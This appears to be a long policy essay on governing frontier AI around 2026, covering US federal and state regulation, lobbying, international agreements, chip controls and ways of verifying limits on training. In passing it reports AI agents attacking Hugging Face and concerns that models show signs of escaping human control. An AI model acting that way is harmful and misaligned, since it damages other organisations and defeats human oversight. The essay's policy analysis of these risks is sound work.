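A regulator can enforce a limit only if it can tell when a company has broken it, and companies know far more about their models than outsiders do. One reason is that companies have most of the computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that their share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models of 2024. A university that wants to study a frontier model usually can't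 build one, so it has to ask a developer for access.

Academics and nonprofits often depend on developers for money too. The AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research, started in 2023 with just over $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of the nonprofit work on AI safety, was an early investor in Anthropic. Researchers who publish findings that embarrass a developer may wonder whether it will grant their next request for access, though none of this proves that anyone has softened a finding.

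The US government tried to reduce this dependence with the National AI Research Resource, a pilot project that has given computing power to hundreds of research teams since 2024. The result is mixed because companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI donated some of that computing power. The trial in Gujarat suggests a better design, in which every developer would have to pay into a common fund and an independent body would assign the money. No researcher would then owe a grant to a particular company. Researchers would still need a separate legal right to access the models.

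Public agencies are short of people and money. For 2026, Congress set aside up to $10 million to expand CAISI, the government's testing office, while Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The FTC planned in 2025 to shrink to about 1,100 employees, who also handle mergers, robocalls and false advertising. The European Commission's AI Office had about 125 staff that year for the whole AI Act.

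Hiring drives have had uneven results. The Biden administration recruited more than 200 AI specialists, but some lost their jobs in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed many recently hired officials. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced a Tech Force of about 1,000 technologists on two-year terms, with help from companies including OpenAI and Google. The program may bring in good engineers quickly, but officials who expect to work for an AI developer afterward have a reason not to upset that company.

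Secrecy makes the shortage worse. A federal official who reveals a company's trade secrets can go to prison. Since 2019 the Supreme Court has also let agencies withhold commercial information from the public if the company normally keeps it private and gave it to the government in confidence. A company can therefore share information with an agency without the public learning it. Classification has similar effects, as the withheld federal testing framework and the cryptographers' silence showed. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a precise account of how someone defeated a model's safeguards would help other attackers.

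In March 2025 the companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The public can't tell how much they share, and the companies had no duty to tell officials about the attack on Hugging Face.

Embedded evaluators are a more promising remedy because they can see a company's work before something goes wrong. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They make cheating in the repeated game visible but don't punish it, which is why Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

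### One national rule or fifty state ones

The states have acted on AI while Congress has not, and the Trump administration has tried to stop the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump pursued much the same aim as the pause by executive order. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. It asked Trump's advisers to draft national rules but exempted child-safety laws from them.

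An executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one did not stop the two most important state laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January. The order probably had more effect on states that were still deciding, since a legislature may hesitate to pass a bill that could get the state sued and lose it a grant.

The case for a single national standard is good. A developer releases one model to the whole country and can't sensibly train a separate one for each state. If California requires a safety measure, people in Texas get it too, although they can't vote for California's legislators. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and even similar laws can differ, as California's and New York's do on the deadline for reporting incidents. A large company can pay lawyers to reconcile these rules, but a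 start-up that builds products on someone else's model may struggle. Catastrophic risk is also a national problem, and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and classified information about weapons.

These arguments support a national standard with real requirements, but not cancelling state laws without replacing them. Congress did something close to the latter in 2003, when it overrode a strict California law on junk email that was about to take effect and replaced it with a weaker federal one. The cost argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall only on large companies.

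The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, offered a compromise by overriding only state laws on model development, for three years. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) cites a law firm's view that these limits could avoid the dispute that had stalled federal privacy bills. The override still made the proposal unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Another option is a federal minimum that states may exceed, as with the minimum wage. This would protect people in states with no AI law but give companies little of the uniformity they want.

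### Why Congress has not acted

By the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies were asking for rules. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter that Americans were also "desperately looking to Washington for leadership", especially on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He mentioned young people who fear that AI is removing entry-level jobs, families worried about energy bills, and farmers worried that data centers will drain their water.

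The company leaders did not agree on who should enforce the rules, so Congress had no single industry proposal to adopt. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares their proposals with existing bodies. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a model from the first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one for stockbrokers. Altman proposed an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

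President Trump opposed all of it, calling the warnings a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the companies could "self-police". David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had argued in August that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China accepted no such limits (Fortune, 2026). Queues are a fair concern for any office with CAISI's budget, but hiring more staff would address them more directly than having no regulator.

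Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers divided over AI regulation even within their own parties. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only measure with a plausible chance before the November elections concerned AI's electricity costs.

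The organisation of Congress makes agreement harder. Different bills would put the testing or control of AI in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security departments, which different committees oversee. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, took part in the September negotiations, but Senator Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, did not. She opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak, so a deal made without her could still have met resistance in the committee.

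In his letter of 19 November, which his office released, Senator Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI and wrote that the Senate was "acting too slowly". Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

Congress has tried both a task force and a joint committee. A bipartisan House task force on AI, co-chaired by Obernolte, made 89 recommendations in December 2024, but it could not write bills, and no general AI law followed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, could write bills and became one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. It also promoted the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. A joint committee on AI could overcome the rivalry between committees, but it would also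 let lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place.

### Money in the elections

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants national rules in place of state ones, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers are the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Such a campaign can also discourage legislators elsewhere from supporting AI bills, since they may not want to face a well-funded opponent.

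The cryptocurrency industry used the same method in 2024. Its main political group spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, and he lost. The following year Congress passed a law the industry wanted on digital dollars. Brown, a Democrat in an increasingly Republican state, might have lost without that spending, but other senators could not be sure he would have.

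Congress can't simply cap this spending, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that companies may spend as much as they like on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Opponents have tried to match the money instead. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That is less than a sixth of what Leading the Future had raised, and voters hear from two sides that both depend on AI industry money.

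AI is on the agenda despite the industry's money. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to regulate AI quickly. But Hickenlooper expects at most 56 Democratic seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of both chambers. A federal AI law therefore depends on Republican votes, and many Republicans want such a law above all to set a single national standard. Democrats might get compulsory testing in exchange for overriding some state laws, provided the override takes effect only when the federal rules do.

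## What keeps countries from cooperating?

A federal law on frontier AI would bind American developers and any foreign company that sells to Americans. It would not stop a developer elsewhere from publishing a model's weights, which a criminal in Ohio could download the same day. Other countries are similarly exposed to American decisions. If someone uses an American model to attack a hospital in Ghana, the local police can look for the attacker, but Ghana's parliament had no say in how the developer tested the model. When the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's customers abroad lost access to the model too, and their governments had no part in the decision.

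Developers can also move. Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. But moving is a limited way to avoid regulation, because the EU's AI Act would still apply to any model a developer offered in Europe, and a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to relocate.

### Could two countries do most of the work?

National laws might be enough if the United States and China pass good ones. Pilz and colleagues estimated that in 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China about 15 per cent. By Stanford's count, American institutions produced 40 of the notable AI models of 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3. Good laws in those two countries would therefore cover nearly every frontier developer. People in other countries, such as Ghana, would benefit without a treaty,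 much as Texans benefit from safety measures that California requires.

Each government mainly counts the harm to its own people. Suppose an American rule costs Americans $10 billion a year and prevents $30 billion of expected harm worldwide, spread in proportion to the size of each economy. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so the rule saves Americans about $7.5 billion, and a government that cared only about Americans would reject it. If the rule prevented $100 billion of harm, the American share would be about $25 billion, and the same government would adopt it alone. Self-interest can therefore lead a country to adopt rules against the largest dangers, but it may also lead the country to reject rules against medium-sized dangers even when the worldwide benefit exceeds the cost.

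A country may not cooperate, even against the largest dangers, if it expects its rival to race ahead. Two governments face the same temptation to rush as two companies in a prisoner's dilemma, but no regulator can penalise the faster government.

### What countries have agreed so far

As of December 2026, only one international agreement on AI creates legal duties, and only for states that ratify it.

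| Instrument | Who takes part | What it obliges them to do |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Report on the evidence; governments have no duties |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, academics and nonprofits | Nothing |
| Network of government AI institutes | Institutes from several countries, including Britain, Japan and Kenya | Nothing, though members test models together |
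| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Leaders of more than 30 countries | Nothing |
| Paris Call | At least six governments and nine companies | Nothing that a court can enforce |

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, call it the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. A state that ratifies it must apply its principles to public agencies, but can choose how to deal with private companies. The treaty doesn't cover national defence. Its drafters deliberately kept the principles general. Druzin and colleagues object that it doesn't specifically address human extinction.

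The UN's two AI bodies, a panel and a dialogue, are for learning and discussion. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries the same evidence and the dialogue gives each of them a voice (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The dialogue met for two days in Geneva in July (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). The United States voted against the panel's membership in February and lost 117 to 2.

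In September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help to verify them and convene governments when models cross dangerous thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The leaders of the United States and China did not join the call.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November, but published lists of its signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are on both lists. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign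 Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion.

The companies promised to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training. They also promised to support outside testing "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that permits little testing now can continue to do so. The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, which seems a fair criticism. Hugging Face signed alongside OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it in July, but the declaration doesn't oblige OpenAI to warn Hugging Face if this happens again. The signatories agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help".

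The promise most likely to matter is a modest commitment by signatories to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in a shared public repository. This would help countries that can't run the tests themselves.

Two larger proposals have yet to be agreed. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so someone else will have to hold governments to that deadline. A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks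 and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place than Paris to test whether the two will agree, but its agreements aren't legally binding.

### Chip controls and model controls

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Chinese laboratories partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips if a data centre uses them to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times.

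On 16 October China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim. The draft covers a company that deploys a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use the model through a website. It also exempts technology that a company has already published, so it would do little to stop dangerous open-weight models from spreading.

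Supporters of chip controls argue that a bigger American lead gives American companies time to be careful. It might, but those companies are also racing each other, and nothing requires them to spend that time on safety.

American export controls on chips also make an agreement to limit AI training harder to reach. Such an agreement would probably start with each country declaring its chips, and China's declaration would show American officials how many had evaded the controls and where to look for smugglers. Chinese officials could also suspect that a limit on computing power was meant to preserve an American lead of about five to one.

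On the other hand, the controls give the United States something to trade. It could sell China more chips in return for inspections of how Chinese laboratories use them. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls instead.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Suppose the two countries agreed not to let anyone train a model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. At that speed, a run at the limit would take about 290,000 chips 100 days and draw roughly 400 megawatts. It would take fewer of the newer chips, but a project of that size would still be hard to hide from satellites or the local power company.

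| What the country declares | What inspectors check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every advanced chip, with its serial number and location | Manufacturers' sales records, and a random sample of chips | Smuggled chips, and chips from an undeclared factory |
| Every large data centre | Satellite images and electricity use | One training run spread over many small sites |
| Every large training run | Records that the chips keep of their work | Tampered records, or training disguised as ordinary use |
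| The operations behind each finished model | Small parts of the training, which they repeat | A stolen model, or a small one trained on a larger model's answers |

Sales records would help because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. They would reveal much less about chips that Chinese factories make for Huawei.

Checking what the chips do is harder than counting them. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that each chip occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep the full record of the training, and inspectors could ask for the part that matches a fingerprint and repeat a little of that training. If the results differed, they would know the record was false.

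If the records are accurate, checking a small sample of chips is enough to detect cheating. Suppose a country declares 1 million chips and secretly uses 290,000 of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who checks ten declared chips at random has only a 3 per cent chance of picking none of those 290,000 (0.71¹⁰). But the country has custody of the chips and might tamper with the records, and a random sample of declared chips can't include undeclared ones.

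A hidden cluster would also become more dangerous over time. With 30,000 undeclared chips, a forbidden training run would take more than two and a half years. But if the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, by the end of that period the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about two months, and that run would be within the limit. The two countries would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

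Inspectors would also visit buildings that contain trade secrets and perhaps military work. Rivals have accepted inspections this intrusive before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory, Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one in Utah, and both checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Vehicle checks would not detect a company moving an AI model's weights, because it can send them out of the building over an ordinary data cable.

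Nobody has built a system to verify international AI agreements, and diplomats have barely begun to discuss one. The French and Dutch versions of the Paris Call list verification among the urgent priorities, though the Dutch version doesn't specify what would be verified. The Canadian version leaves the word out.

### Which countries could carry out an agreement?

A country that signs an agreement needs people who can test models, receive incident reports and respond to them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assesses how ready 24 countries are to do this. A group within the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, published it in November 2026. The team scored each country on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August.

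Most of the 24 countries did relatively well on institutions, such as having a responsible ministry. They did worse on testing models, checking that companies comply and holding anyone accountable. On several indicators, fewer than 30 per cent of the countries (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements. These indicators included sharing reports of incidents and near misses, and controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The team also found clear gaps in exchanging information across borders and rehearsing joint responses.

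The study has limits. A law can earn a good score even if nobody enforces it, and a country with a capable but secretive testing office can earn a poor one. The team warns readers not to treat the scores as a ranking. The sample probably makes the world as a whole look better than it is, since a country with no AI policy would have given the researchers little to assess.

Weak incident reporting matters more internationally than at home. If an AI agent breaks into a port's computers in Mombasa and then tries Rotterdam, a warning from Kenya could prevent the second attack. Rich countries therefore have a selfish reason to pay for Kenya's capacity to report incidents. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed that governments, companies and charities fund regional pools of AI chips. These would let more countries run their own tests, though the chips would be of little use without engineers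 who know what to test for.

In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) proposes that countries each build this capacity and then connect it. His precedent is internet security. After a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, response teams formed in many countries and industries, and in 1990 they created a forum to share what they learned. Komaitis points out that a researcher in Nairobi may notice failures in local languages that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss.

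Sharing information can help countries find problems, but it can't make them accept a limit on AI training, which would require them to give up an advantage. The response teams that shared information had little reason to cheat because they all wanted to stop the same attackers.

### Who would write the rules?

Governments outside the richest countries have reasons to distrust a safety agreement. Sierra Leone is the only poor country on the longer list of Paris Call signatories, and none of the signatory companies is from Africa, Latin America, India or China. Guterres has said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

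India refused to join the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and forbade everyone else to acquire any. A cap on AI training could look just as unfair, because the United States would keep the models and data centres it already has while the cap would keep other countries from catching up.

Rules on open-weight models could also hurt poorer countries the most. A university in Nairobi can run a downloaded model without asking an American company for permission or paying it for each answer. If rich countries restricted these releases because of the danger from biological weapons, which might be real, Kenya would become more dependent on a few foreign companies. Its government would also have to rely on those companies' description of the risk, because it can't inspect their most advanced models.

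Working through the UN would ease the distrust, since every country has a vote there. At this year's General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But most of those leaders' countries have no frontier developers to regulate, and the United States has already voted against a UN panel that can only write reports. An agreement among only the countries that matter most would be quicker to reach, but more of the world would resent it.

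### What Qiushi published and what China does

Some people close to the Chinese government fear the same dangers as Bengio and his colleagues. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

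The readiness study supports this reading. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei as well as British and French safety researchers. Qiao and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. This is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris. The study doesn't bind any of the companies, though, and Qiao and colleagues consider the most extreme risks poorly understood and less pressing than crime, false information and failures in critical systems.

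China's conduct is less encouraging. It stayed out of the Paris Call, its mandatory chatbot tests don't cover loss of control, and its companies keep publishing the weights of capable models. American conduct is also inconsistent. President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax while his own officials were reportedly asking laboratories to pause dangerous research.

The one precedent for agreement is from November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give anything up, since neither wanted a machine to make that decision, but it shows that they can agree when a shared danger is specific enough. They might also agree on a duty to warn each other when an AI system escapes.

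Better evidence about China may come soon. In November its planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and to set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. If those standards require developers to test for loss of control before release, they will be much stronger evidence than an essay.

### Nuclear inspectors and airline safety

Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments "acted to hold their makers to account". Supporters of an international AI agency most often cite nuclear safeguards and civil aviation, which worked for quite different reasons.

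Countries that joined the 1968 treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure it. They can do this because plutonium and enriched uranium are rare, hard to make and easy to detect. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. In return for joining, these countries got help with civilian nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union, though bitter rivals, both wanted fewer countries to have the bomb.

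The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has failed at times. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

Advanced chips resemble enriched uranium in some ways, since they are physical and few factories can make them. But they have millions of ordinary uses, and the dangerous product is a file that anyone can copy. An AI agreement would also be harder politically, because it would have to begin by restraining the United States and China, whereas the nuclear rules the superpowers agreed to mostly restrained other countries.

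Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each country controls its own airspace and can refuse foreign aircraft that don't meet the agreed minimum standards, so aviation safety didn't require a bargain between rivals. An airline that wants to land in New York has a commercial reason to comply. In January 2014, American officials decided that India's safety regulator fell short, and Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until India corrected the problems the following year. Countries can also act without waiting for the country that built the aircraft. In March 2019, after two crashes, China grounded Boeing's 737 Max two days before the United States did.

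A country can make access to its market conditional on meeting its rules when a model stays on its developer's servers. If the EU, India and Brazil accepted only models that had passed a common test, most developers would probably take the test, whatever their own governments thought. This would not work for an open-weight model, because people could download and run a copy without any government's approval.

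Aviation officials also know what makes an aircraft safe, because investigators have studied a century of crashes and shared their findings. AI has no agreed test for loss of control, and nobody wants to develop one by learning from disasters. Near misses are the best alternative source of evidence, but the readiness study found that few countries have a stable system for sharing reports of them.

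### Does international law already require regulation?

Druzin and colleagues argue that governments have a legal duty to regulate AI's threat to human survival, even without a new treaty. They claim that experts cannot rule out human extinction from AI, and that this uncertainty doesn't excuse delay because the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They add that human-rights law obliges states to protect the right to life, including against threats that private companies create.

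The argument has some support in environmental law. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states must take care to prevent significant harm to the climate, partly by regulating companies. If governments must control companies whose pollution does harm abroad, it seems odd that they could ignore an AI laboratory whose model might kill people there.

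The precautionary step is easier to attack. Druzin and colleagues admit that lawyers still debate what the precautionary principle requires, and international courts have been reluctant to declare it binding on every state. Extinction by AI is also a forecast, whereas scientists can measure the harm that smoke and greenhouse gases cause.

The right to life has a firmer legal basis, but it only weakly binds the two most important countries, China and the United States. China signed the main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998 and has never ratified it. The United States has ratified the treaty but denies that it applies to people outside American territory, so in its view a patient in Ghana could not rely on it.

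A duty to regulate also leaves open which rule a government should adopt. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing rules did not address the existential threat. This is less true now that the EU's code and, in part, California's SB 53 cover loss of control. A government could claim that rules like these, or much weaker ones, fulfill its duty. It could also argue that people protected by the same right would die if a useful medical model were delayed.

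The climate opinion suggests a way to use the argument. Law students in the Pacific first campaigned for it, and the island state of Vanuatu took up their campaign and eventually got the General Assembly to request the opinion. A country such as Barbados could try the same with AI, and neither the United States nor China could veto the request. The court's answer would not be binding, but it could give judges and legislators in other countries a clearer account of what careful regulation requires.
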